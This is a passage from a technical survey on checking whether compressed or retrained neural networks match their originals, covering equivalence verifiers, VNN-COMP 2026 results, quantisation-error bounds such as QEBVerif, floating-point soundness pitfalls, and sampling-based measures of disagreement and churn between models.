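Teuber and colleagues compared NNEquiv-L with Kleine Büning and colleagues' mixed-integer tool on nine pairs of networks. The ACAS Xu candidates were either retrained networks of the same shape or smaller distilled ones. The digit classifiers took 8 × 8 pixel images as input. Each run used one processor thread and had a time limit of three hours.

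| Pair | Property | Region enumeration | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1-1, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 167 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 1-1, distilled | ε = 0.05 | 85 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 1-2, retrained | ε = 0.05 | 327 s | timeout |
| ACAS Xu 1-2, distilled | ε = 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | ε = 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | top-1 | 14 s | 4 s |
| Digits, medium | top-1 | 95 s | 4 s |
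| Digits, large | top-1 | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, larger | top-1 | 707 s | 386 s |

Region enumeration was faster on all four ACAS Xu pairs, while the mixed-integer program was faster on four of the five digit pairs. Teuber and colleagues suspect that the number of inputs explains this, because their linear programs took much longer with 64 inputs than with five.

These times don't indicate how often a compressed network would pass. Teuber and colleagues trained the candidates so that they were likely to match the originals on part of the input space, then picked regions that were just difficult enough for the exact version of their own algorithm. Tighter tolerances take longer to prove. The mixed-integer tool began to time out on three of the ACAS Xu pairs once ε fell to 0.05.

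The retrained ACAS Xu networks have the same shape as the originals, so the comparison could include ReluDiff. Their weights differ from the originals' by 0.48 on average, compared with about 0.0001 for the truncated networks on which ReluDiff had performed well. For ε of 5 or less, ReluDiff was much slower than region enumeration, and it timed out at smaller tolerances.

Another test measured how well the tools refute equivalence, using 900 regions that each contained a counterexample. NNEquiv-L found a counterexample in 890 of them within two minutes each, and the mixed-integer tool did so in 305. Without its initial tightening of the ReLU ranges, the mixed-integer tool found 315, in half the time per counterexample. But Teuber and colleagues had built these regions by sampling random inputs until the two networks disagreed and drawing a box around each such input, so running both networks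 on the centre of each box would have found all 900 counterexamples. The test therefore compares the two tools but does not show that either finds counterexamples that sampling would miss.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150, and a timeout scores nothing. Speed earns no bonus. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, which encourages teams to have their tools report "unknown" when a result is uncertain.

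Two of the benchmarks, isomorphic ACAS Xu and monotonic ACAS Xu, use several network declarations per query. Each has 50 instances and allows about 100 seconds per instance. The table compares them with the long-standing ACAS Xu benchmark for single networks, which allows 116 seconds per instance. It lists the four tools that solved at least one isomorphic instance.

| Tool | Single network, 186 instances | Isomorphic, 50: proven | Isomorphic, 50: refuted | Monotonic, 50: refuted |
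|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 40 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 34 | 4 | 50 |
| CORA | 184 | 28 | 4 | 47 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won the competition overall, settled every isomorphic instance. It bounds a network's outputs by linear functions of the input, and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. For small networks it can also pass these bounds to a mixed-integer program. Vibecheck combines several such techniques, and its developers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, works with zonotopes, as does PyRAT.

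PyRAT proved more isomorphic instances than Vibecheck or CORA but found none of the four counterexamples. Its developers say it can handle the new queries because its zonotopes keep track of relations between the inputs and the networks.

On the single-network benchmark, the same four tools solved 98.9% to 100% of the instances, compared with 64% to 100% on the isomorphic one. A second network doubles the number of ReLUs, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of doubling alone, because the properties and regions may be quite different. Developers have also had years to tune their tools on the single-network benchmark, which still uses the ten properties from *Reluplex*. Under the 2026 time limit, a tool can spend at most an hour and a half in total, across all 45 networks, on the property that took that solver about 110 hours.

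Every answer in the monotonic benchmark was a counterexample, and four tools, including NNV from Vanderbilt University, found all 50. A program that only searches for counterexamples could have earned full marks, so the benchmark did not test whether tools can prove properties.

The isomorphic results are more informative, but Ladner and colleagues do not say whether the benchmark's queries concern ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence, how large the input regions are, or how the paired networks differ. A proof that two networks stay within a loose tolerance of each other on a tiny region would count as much as a proof of a tight tolerance on a large one. They count 50 networks in the benchmark, but ACAS Xu has only 45, so some must be variants unless the figure counts pairs. The benchmark files are public, and a reader who wants to rely on these results should inspect them first.

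ACAS Xu networks are also tiny, with about 13,000 parameters each. Another benchmark uses VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. The competition included no comparison of two networks of that size. It also didn't include NNEquiv, VeryDiff or any other tool built for equivalence, so its results can't show whether a general verifier with a GPU now outperforms them. α,β-CROWN proved fewer ACAS Xu queries than VeryDiff in the earlier comparison, but it ran on a single processor thread there.

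Several other benchmarks involve two networks that their designers merged into one file. In one, a generator draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property requires the estimate to match the request. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled 20 of the 21 instances. In another, a generator produces the view from a taxiing aircraft, and a controller uses it to steer. Nine tools solved all 60 instances. CAISAR's merged queries had all timed out or gone unconfirmed, but these results show that merging alone does not make a property too hard to check. However, both benchmarks have only four or five inputs, and they chain two networks instead of comparing them.

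### Checking a counterexample

Roy and colleagues define a counterexample in VNN-LIB 2.0 as values for the declared inputs only. To check it, a user first confirms that the values satisfy the input constraints, including the equalities between the two networks' inputs. If the solver returned inputs for f and g that differ in the last digit, the user can copy one over the other and restart the check. The user then runs each original network file on its input and tests whether the outputs violate the property. Any outputs that the solver reported are irrelevant, and the competition organisers discard them.

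Rounding makes some cases unclear. A solver and the program that runs the network may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different outputs. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to miss any constraint by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this changes the problem, because one tool can prove the exact property while another correctly refutes the loosened one. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the inputs, and they separate exact violations from those that miss an output constraint by at most 0.0001. For a query that looks for outputs more than 0.05 apart, the outcomes would be:

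| Recomputed difference | Status | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05002 | exact violation | 10 points, and any tool that claimed a proof loses 150 |
| 0.04995 | violation within tolerance | 10 points, but another tool's proof stands |
| 0.0498 | not a counterexample | the tool loses 150 points |

Someone who wants to deploy the candidate should treat the middle case as undecided, because the two networks differ by almost exactly the tolerance and rounding on the deployed hardware may put the difference on either side of it. If a slightly larger ε is acceptable for the application, proving the property for that ε would resolve the question.

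A tolerance of 0.0001 suits outputs close to 1 but can be too small for larger ones. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers around 1,500 are about 0.00012 apart, so if two ACAS Xu networks gave their scores on the original scale, a single rounding step could exceed the tolerance. Such outputs need a tolerance proportional to their size.

A bug in reporting counterexamples can ruin the score of an otherwise working tool. Agate proved 85 of the single-network ACAS Xu instances, but a last-minute error corrupted its counterexamples. It lost 150 points on each of 46 instances and finished that benchmark with a score of −6,050.

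Proofs are harder to check, because a bare "unsatisfiable" contains nothing to rerun. The organisers detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which samples inputs and optimises from the most promising ones, also reports "unsatisfiable" when its search finds no violation. Its developer states that these answers are unsound, yet it received points for 115 such "proofs" on single-network ACAS Xu and no penalty. The absence of penalties is therefore weaker evidence that a tool is sound than agreement between tools that use different methods. On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN probably also proved all 40 instances that PyRAT proved, which would leave at most six proofs without such agreement.

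One benchmark tests soundness by hiding counterexamples where ordinary searches tend to miss them. On this benchmark, the organisers marked eight of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's as incorrect. The construction from the complexity proof could supply similar tests for equivalence checkers. If the constraints describe a tiny box of inputs, the two networks differ by ε or more only inside that box, so a tool that declares them equivalent is wrong. In the longer term, the organisers want solvers to output proofs that an independent program can check.

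### Same function, different difficulty

The number of neurons in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. ReluSplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. According to Ladner and colleagues, it does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that a neuron's input a lies between 1 and 3 on the region of interest. The neuron is always active, so a solver can treat it as linear. Now replace its input with

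```
ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a) + 2
```

This expression equals a for every value of a, so the network's function does not change. But a − 2 lies between −1 and 1, so both new ReLUs are unstable. At a = 2, each outputs zero. A solver that approximates them separately, with the relaxation from the mixed-integer program, must allow each to reach 0.5, so it can only bound the expression between 1.5 and 2.5. To recover the exact value, the solver has to split into cases, and every neuron rewritten in this way can require another split.

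The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark combines instances from earlier years with rewritten versions, which have three times the time limit. The property holds in 96 of the 120 instances and fails in the other 24. Seven tools found all 24 counterexamples, but the number of properties they proved ranged from 96 for α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck to 70 for PyRAT and 9 for n2v. Rewriting probably affects proofs more than counterexample searches, since a search that only runs the network gets the same outputs from either version. The published totals do not separate original from rewritten instances, so they don't show how much time the rewriting alone adds.

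An equivalence property can be hard to prove even when it is true for a simple reason. For example, a network and its rewritten version agree on every input, apart from rounding. But their layers differ, so an isomorphic-to line does not apply and differential verification has no ready-made pairing. A complete solver would have to work through the added ReLUs.

An engineer can also simplify a network before verifying it by deleting neurons that are always inactive on a given input region and folding those that are always active into the next layer. The solver then only has to split on the unstable neurons. The proof applies to the simplified network, so someone still has to establish that it computes the same function as the original on that region.

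## Comparing a quantised network with its original

The differential verifiers described earlier accounted for reduced precision only in the weights. A fully quantised network computes with integers, so it also rounds its inputs and the outputs of its hidden layers. A comparison with the floating-point original has to include this rounding.

### From real numbers to integers

Quantisation turns a real number V into an integer, and a second formula turns the integer back into an approximation of V:

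```
V_int = clamp(round(V / s) + z, lowest, highest)
V̂     = s · (V_int − z)
```

The scale s is the gap between neighbouring values that the integers can represent, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. Clamping, also called clipping, replaces any integer outside the available range with the nearest end of that range. With s = 0.01, z = 100 and integers from 0 to 255, the representable values run from −1 to 1.55. The number 0.237 becomes 124, which stands for 0.24, an error of 0.003. The number 2 would need the integer 300, which clamping reduces to 255. That stands for 1.55, an error of 0.45. Rounding causes an error of at most s/2, but clamping can cause an error of any size. A larger scale reduces clamping but makes rounding coarser.

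Zhang, Song and Sun (2022), in *QEBVerif*, use a zero point of 0 and scales that are powers of two. In their small example, the original network f has two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output:

```
h₁ = ReLU( 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)
output = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂
```

The quantised network g stores weights and hidden values in steps of 1/4, and inputs in steps of 1/16. Its weights are the integers 5, −1, −3, 3, 1 and 3. For the integer input (9, 6), the two networks compute:

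| Step | Original f | Quantised g |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.6 and 0.4 | 9 and 6 |
| Before activation | 0.64 and −0.10 | 39/16 = 2.44 and −9/16 = −0.56 |
| After activation | 0.64 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Output | 0.192 | 2/16 = 0.125 |

The quantised network first adds up whole-number products, such as 5 × 9 − 1 × 6 = 39. It then divides the sum by 16 to convert it to steps of 1/4, rounds the result, and clamps it at 0, which also applies the ReLU. The final error is −0.067, partly because f divides the input integer 9 by 15 to get 0.6, while g treats it as 9/16, or about 0.56.

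Integer sums are exact as long as the register that holds them (the accumulator) is wide enough. The product of two signed 8-bit integers can be as large as 16,384. The sum of two such products can overflow a 16-bit accumulator, while a 32-bit accumulator can hold the sum of any 131,071 of them. The formulas in *QEBVerif* place no limit on the sum, so anyone who applies a proof to a real chip has to check separately that its accumulators cannot overflow.

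### The error bound as a property

Zhang and colleagues require the outputs of g, converted back to real numbers, to stay within ε of those of f. For 8-bit inputs, the property is

```
|g(x̂) − f(x̂ / 255)| < ε   for every integer input x̂ within r of x̂₀
```

This is ε-equivalence on a box of whole numbers. For classifiers, Zhang and colleagues apply it only to the score of the class f predicts at the centre x̂₀, so a proof does not show that both networks choose the same class.

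The property also does not cover the effect of rounding the original input. If a sensor reading lies between two grid points, g receives the nearest one, and the property compares g with f on that grid point. Before quantisation, f would have received the reading itself, so the difference between f on the reading and f on the grid point needs a separate bound.

In the small example, a box of radius 1 around (9, 6) contains nine inputs, and Zhang and colleagues give a maximum error of 0.067. When they quantise the weights but leave the hidden values unrounded, the maximum is 0.044, so an analysis that ignores the rounding of hidden values would understate the error by about a third.

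Even the rule for rounding ties can matter. On the input (9, 5), the first hidden neuron of g computes 40/16 = 2.5. If the program rounds this up to 3, the output error is 0.0085. Many programs instead round ties to the nearest even number, here 2, which makes the error 0.071. The property with ε = 0.07 is therefore true if the program rounds ties up, but false if it rounds them to even.

### Worst-case and typical errors

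Rounding a neuron's weights to the nearest 0.01 changes each weight by at most 0.005. If the neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and all the errors have the same sign and the maximum size, its weighted sum is off by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5.

Much of the rounding error usually cancels. If the errors are independent and uniformly distributed between −0.005 and 0.005, each has a standard deviation of 0.01/√12, or about 0.0029. The sum of 100 errors has a standard deviation √100 times that, or about 0.03. About one in 2,000 such neurons would then have an error above 0.1 in either direction, and the worst case, an error of 0.5, is more than 17 standard deviations from zero. With n inputs, the worst case grows in proportion to n and the standard deviation only in proportion to √n, so the gap between them widens in larger layers.

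The independence assumption can fail. If all 100 weights are 0.124, each is rounded to 0.12, and the sum is off by 0.4.

A verifier also has access to the actual weights, so it can compute the neuron's error exactly for one fixed input. If the inputs can vary, it must again consider the worst case. Suppose each input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The error is largest when every input is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as the corresponding weight error. It then equals the sum of the weight errors' absolute values, which is about 0.25 for uniformly distributed errors. If the inputs are 1s and −1s with random signs, the error is typically about 0.03. A proof has to cover both kinds of input, but a test set is likely to contain only the second.

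Some work proves bounds on the average error instead. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) gives mean-square guarantees for quantising a network layer by layer, and parts of its mathematics are checked in the proof assistant Lean. Such a guarantee is closer to what a test set measures, but it allows large errors on rare inputs.

### How QEBVerif works

QEBVerif first tracks the difference between the two networks from layer to layer, as ReluDiff does. It converts the quantised weights back to real numbers and bounds the difference before each activation in the same way. It then widens the range by half a quantisation step in each direction to cover the rounding of the hidden value.

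The activation needs new rules because g also clamps values at the top of its range. With four bits and steps of 1/4, a hidden value cannot exceed 3.75. If both neurons receive 5, f passes on 5 and g passes on 3.75, so the activation creates a difference, which cannot happen with two ReLUs given equal inputs. A neuron in f has three possible states on an input region and one in g has six, so QEBVerif distinguishes 18 combinations, compared with nine in ReluDiff.

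On a box of radius 3 in the small example, this analysis puts the output error between −0.245 and 0.118. Subtracting separately computed ranges for the two networks gives −0.354 to 0.330. Running both networks on all 49 inputs shows that the true errors lie between −0.152 and 0.002.

QEBVerif has an interval version and a symbolic version. The interval version stores only a lower and an upper bound for each difference. The symbolic version bounds each neuron of both networks by linear formulas in the inputs and subtracts one formula from the other, so that shared terms can cancel. If the resulting range lies between −ε and ε, the proof is complete.

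Otherwise, QEBVerif writes both networks as one mixed-integer program and uses the solver Gurobi to search for an input with an error of at least ε. Integer variables suit this task because they can express rounding exactly. For example, the constraint n − 0.5 ≤ v ≤ n + 0.5 makes the whole number n equal to v rounded to the nearest integer, except that it allows either answer at a tie. QEBVerif can also narrow the search by adding the difference ranges from the first stage as constraints.

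### What QEBVerif proved

Zhang and colleagues tested 4-, 6-, 8- and 10-bit versions of an ACAS Xu network. They used five centre points and five tolerances from 0.05 to 0.4, for a total of 25 tasks at each radius. The symbolic analysis alone, which took one to three seconds per task, proved the following numbers:

| Bits | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 13 | r = 19 | r = 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
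| 6 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 24 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

At 4 bits the interval version did better, with 15 proofs at r = 3 and nine at r = 6. Zhang and colleagues explain that the symbolic version adds a large rounding error at every neuron, which grows from layer to layer. The first stage cannot refute a property, so the properties in some of the unproved tasks may be false.

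For networks this small, it is simpler to run both networks on every input in the box. The inputs are whole numbers, so a box of radius 13 around a five-number input contains at most 27⁵, or about 14 million, of them. An ordinary computer could probably do this within a minute, which would show whether the property holds, apart from rounding in f. This is impossible for MNIST images, where even a radius of 3 allows up to 7⁷⁸⁴ inputs.

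Zhang and colleagues ran the full procedure on about 2,700 tasks, with a limit of one hour per task. The tasks covered the ACAS Xu network at the three smallest radii and four MNIST classifiers with one to three hidden layers. The symbolic analysis alone settled 60.19% of the tasks. Adding the mixed-integer program raised this to 85.67%, and also passing the difference ranges to the program raised it to 88.59%, or 79 more tasks.

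The bounds are looser for deeper networks. For 8-bit MNIST classifiers with one, two and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the symbolic error ranges had average widths of 1.02, 2.14 and 3.48. For the largest classifier, with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average width was 6.2. The symbolic analysis proved only 27 of the 150 tasks for that classifier, although the tolerances ran from 1 to 8. Ranges computed separately for the two networks were 226 wide on average.

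Yet the 8-bit version of this classifier labelled 98.01% of the test images correctly, slightly more than the original's 97.97%. The contrast arises partly because the range of 6.2 is only an upper limit, and the true worst case may be much smaller. The range also covers every image within three grey levels of a test image, including variants that make many rounding errors add up. Accuracy is also unaffected by changes in the scores that leave the label correct. Neither result shows how often the two networks assign different labels.

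### How far newer work reaches

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds quantisation error with zonotopes, the sets with shared unknowns that VeryDiff also uses. The method handles rounding and clamping in one step. For a neuron whose input x lies between −4 and 4, in units of one rounding step, it puts the output within 1.2 of the line 0.53x + 0.93. Approximating the rounding first and the clamping afterwards would widen the band to about ±1.4 and introduce two unknowns instead of one. A second version adds linear constraints that exclude impossible values, such as outputs below zero, and computes the final bounds with linear programming.

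The test covered ten ACAS Xu networks at 6, 8 and 10 bits, around a single centre point. The table gives the average width of the error range.

| Radius | Plain zonotopes | With constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175 | 112 | 74 |
| 19 | 512 | 327 | 194 |
| 26 | 1,108 | 706 | 435 |

The constrained version gives tighter bounds than QEBVerif's symbolic analysis at the two smallest radii, and plain zonotopes take only a few milliseconds. But proving ε = 0.4, the loosest tolerance in the earlier ACAS Xu tests, requires a range at most 0.8 wide, and every average width in the table exceeds that. The width also depends heavily on the centre point. At 10 bits and radius 6, QEBVerif's ranges were 2.8 wide on average here, compared with 0.06 in Zhang and colleagues' own test on one network and five points.

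Debbas and colleagues analyse the two networks separately and subtract the results. At radius 19, changing the number of bits altered the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, so almost none of their width can come from quantisation. Sharing input unknowns between the networks barely changed the average width, probably because of the approximation errors at the activations. A third zonotope for the difference, as in VeryDiff, might let these errors cancel, but Debbas and colleagues did not test one.

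The comparison also leaves out QEBVerif's mixed-integer stage, so it does not show which method would settle more properties.

Verifiers exist for networks with one-bit weights, but Zhang and colleagues note that these check a single network and cannot bound its distance from the original. Even checking a single quantised network can be difficult. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) studies networks that process graphs, and reports that its verification tool ran into scalability limits.

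*When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) derives error formulas for transformers, the architecture behind language models. The formulas combine the errors in each part of a quantised attention layer, which mixes information from different positions in a text, into a bound on the error in the layer's output. They require limits on the size of the numbers entering the layer. Worst-case errors add up over dozens of layers, so the bounds could easily become too large to be useful, as already happens in much smaller networks. For language models, comparing samples of the original and quantised models' answers is usually more practical.

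### Why a proof can fail for the running program

Solvers that treat networks as functions on real numbers ignore floating-point rounding, whose effect depends on the order of the operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the computer cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. But 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find counterexamples to robustness claims by MIPVerify, a complete verifier. They started from a test image that MIPVerify had declared robust and darkened it until the verifier could only just prove robustness. Among the permitted variants of this image, they found the one on which the correct class had the smallest lead. They then changed its pixels at random by at most 0.0000002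 at a time, on a scale from 0 to 1, until the network, when run, gave a different class.

The test ran the same trained networks with five ways of computing a convolution, on 32 images from each of two datasets, for a total of 320 cases. The search found counterexamples in 82 of them. With the Winograd algorithm, a fast method with larger rounding errors, it found counterexamples for 32 of the 64 images, but with matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor it found them for only eight. Jia and Rinard chose images at the limit of what the verifier could prove, so their success rate does not apply to ordinary inputs.

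Leaving some slack, for example by proving ε = 0.04 when the application needs 0.05, is sensible, but it guarantees nothing unless someone also bounds the program's rounding error. Jia and Rinard built a network in which a neuron should always output zero but sometimes outputs a tiny positive number because of rounding. A later layer can multiply this number by 10⁷, which changes the final scores by whole units. An engineer who accepts a candidate network from an untrusted source would have to consider such constructions.

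Integer arithmetic removes much of the problem because the order of an integer sum does not matter as long as no accumulator overflows. Jia and Rinard suggest quantisation as a way to make the program match the verifier's model. But the comparison still involves the floating-point original, and some runtimes also use floating-point numbers to rescale integers between layers. A small error in rescaling can turn 2.4999999 into 2.5000001, which changes the rounded value from 2 to 3. In the small example, that would move a hidden value by 0.25. QEBVerif avoids floating-point scales by using powers of two, but its own calculations use 32-bit floating-point numbers.

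VNN-LIB 2.0 lets a query declare number types, but a type such as float32 does not fix the order in which a program adds numbers. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. A user should keep a matching record for both networks:

- the number types of the weights, hidden values and accumulators, with the scales, zero points and rounding rule
- the runtime and its version, including the algorithm it uses for each kind of layer
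- the processor, and any setting that lets it use lower precision
- the order of operations, including whether the runtime merges layers or adds numbers in parallel

Roy and colleagues add the ONNX and VNN-LIB versions, which people sometimes omit. If any of these details changes after the proof, the user should check that the proof's assumptions still hold and rerun the test inputs, especially those whose error came close to ε.

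## Measuring how often two classifiers agree

Proofs of equivalence have so far covered only small networks. Counting how often two models' answers differ only requires running them, so it works for models of any size. The property is then a bound p ≤ δ on the disagreement rate p for inputs drawn from a distribution D. A sample cannot establish this bound with certainty, so the claim also needs a confidence level, such as 95%.

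### The bound from a random sample

To test the property, choose a sample size n, draw n inputs independently from D, run both models on each and count the disagreements, k. This takes no labels. If the true rate is p, k follows a binomial distribution, and the upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence is the p that solves

```
Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,   summing over i = 0, …, k
```

The left side is the probability of seeing at most k disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were higher than p, this probability would be below 5%. For k = 0, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With no disagreements in 2,995 samples, the bound is just below 0.1%. The same bound requires about 4,740 samples if there is one disagreement and about 6,290 if there are two.

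Statisticians call the two-sided version the Clopper–Pearson interval. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) uses it to estimate how often 15 language models all fail on the same question. All 15 failed on 16 of 480 questions (3.3%), and the interval runs from 1.9% to 5.4%.

The sample size depends on δ and the confidence level, but not on the number of inputs or neurons. A small bound still requires many samples. For example, bounding the disagreement rate at 0.01% takes 29,956 samples without a disagreement. Sampling cannot show that the rate is zero.

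The calculation fails if the samples are not independent. For example, 2,995 frames from ten videos contain far less information than 2,995 unrelated images. It also fails if a team adds samples until the bound looks good enough, or reports only the best of several candidates. If 20 candidates each disagree with the reference on 0.1% of inputs, and the team tests each on its own 2,995 samples, there is a 64% chance that at least one shows no disagreement.

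### Changed inputs and rare groups

The bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the sample. If one applicant in 10,000 has a credit score on which the two loan networks disagree, a sample of 2,995 will probably contain no such applicants. If an advertising campaign then raises their share to 5%, the networks will disagree on 5% of applications.

A limit on how much the distribution changes would preserve part of the guarantee. If no input becomes more than c times as likely, the rate is at most cδ. If no event's probability changes by more than t, the rate is at most δ + t, so a change of two percentage points could raise the rate from 0.1% to 2.1%. Drawing a new sample is usually easier than justifying such a limit.

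How often two language models agree can depend strongly on the inputs. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared models with compressed versions of themselves and counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B Chat flipped 2.8% of its answers on HellaSwag (everyday sentence completion), 5.7% on MMLU (exam questions) and 18.3% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

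If a group makes up a share q of the inputs, an overall bound of δ limits the group's disagreement rate only to δ/q. For a group that is 1% of inputs, an overall bound of 0.1% allows a rate of 10%. Bounding the group's rate at 0.1% takes 2,995 samples from that group. Random sampling would need about 300,000 inputs to supply them, so it makes sense to sample the group directly. To bound ten groups at once with 95% confidence overall, one can allow each bound a 0.5% chance of error, which takes 5,296 samples per group. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that quantisation damages some populations more than others and that averages hide this.

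### Two models with equal accuracy

Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each with four options:

| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both right | 720 |
| f right, g wrong | 80 |
| f wrong, g right | 80 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 70 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 50 |

Both models are 80% accurate, but they disagree on 210 questions, or 21%. If g replaces f, 80 answers change from right to wrong (negative flips) and 80 from wrong to right (positive flips).

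Published rates are hard to compare because authors count different things. Yan and colleagues divide negative flips by all test items, which gives 8% here. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide them by the items the old model got right, which gives 10%. Dutta and colleagues add both kinds of flip, which gives 16%, and leave out questions on which both models are wrong. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) also treats changes from one wrong answer to another as benign, although the new error can be more harmful. Reporting all five counts lets readers compute any of these rates.

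The counts also show how precisely the test compares the two accuracies. Only the 160 flips affect the difference, so its standard error is about √160/1,000, or 1.3 percentage points. Despite the tie, one model's true accuracy could be about 2.5 points higher than the other's.

### Correcting for chance and accuracy

The two models agree on 79% of the questions. Much of this is unavoidable, because two models that are usually right must usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure, error consistency, which corrects for this. It first counts how often the models are both right or both wrong, here 84%. Independent models with the same accuracy would do so on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Error consistency is the excess over chance, divided by the largest possible excess:

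```
(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50
```

Goel and colleagues object that this treats two different wrong answers as agreement. It also ignores the models' probabilities. Two models that assign probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) to two options choose differently, even though their probabilities are nearly the same, while models that assign (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) make the same choice with very different confidence.

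Their own measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form but changes both terms. The observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The chance agreement assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. With m options per question,

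```
observed = average over questions of Σ p₁(option) · p₂(option)
chance   = a₁·a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)
CAPA     = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

If only the chosen answers are available, each gets probability 1. In the example, the observed agreement is then 0.79, the chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.39.

The probabilistic version of CAPA is unsuitable for checking whether a candidate matches its reference, because it can give identical models a score of zero. Suppose two identical models give the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question. The observed agreement and the chance agreement are then both 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so CAPA is zero. When CAPA is computed from only the chosen answers, identical models score 1 unless they are always right, in which case the formula divides zero by zero.

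### Churn between versions

In *Launch and Iterate*, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues studied churn, the disagreement between successive versions of a model. Ideally, an update would change only predictions that it corrects. In practice, it also makes changes whose gains and losses cancel out, which they call unnecessary churn. For example, an update that raises accuracy from 80% to 82% might change 12% of the predictions, although correcting 2% would have been enough.

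Retraining alone causes churn, as with the two equally accurate classifiers of Yan and colleagues. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) also reports churn between five runs of one image classifier, all about 76% accurate. The starting weights, the order of the training examples and the hardware can all introduce randomness. The churn between two such runs is a useful baseline for judging a compressed model, which should agree with its original more often than a retrained model does.

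In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues (2024) try to estimate churn before an update. They consider all models whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best and derive the expected churn between them. A future update is likely to come from this set, so the predictions on which its models disagree are most at risk of changing.

Sheng and Lu tested whether one can predict negative flips when a language model is updated, using four families of open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they first looked only at questions that the old model had answered correctly. When they ranked these from the new model's least confident answer to its most confident, a flipped question came above an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Picking out the questions the old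 model got right requires labels, however. On the full set, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both versions get wrong.

They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they describe showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three programming problems out of 164. They chose the warning signal after seeing the results.

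### Answer flips after compression

Dutta and colleagues tested six ways of quantising five chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families on seven main tasks. Accuracy usually stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B had the same 77.2% accuracy as the original, but 6.1% of the answers had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, in about equal numbers.

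The flip rate depends on more than the number of bits. On MMLU, one 8-bit version of the same model flipped 13.6% of answers. Another 8-bit version, which kept 16-bit numbers for the values passed between layers, flipped only 0.6%. Including changes from one wrong answer to another raises the 13.6% to 20.9%.

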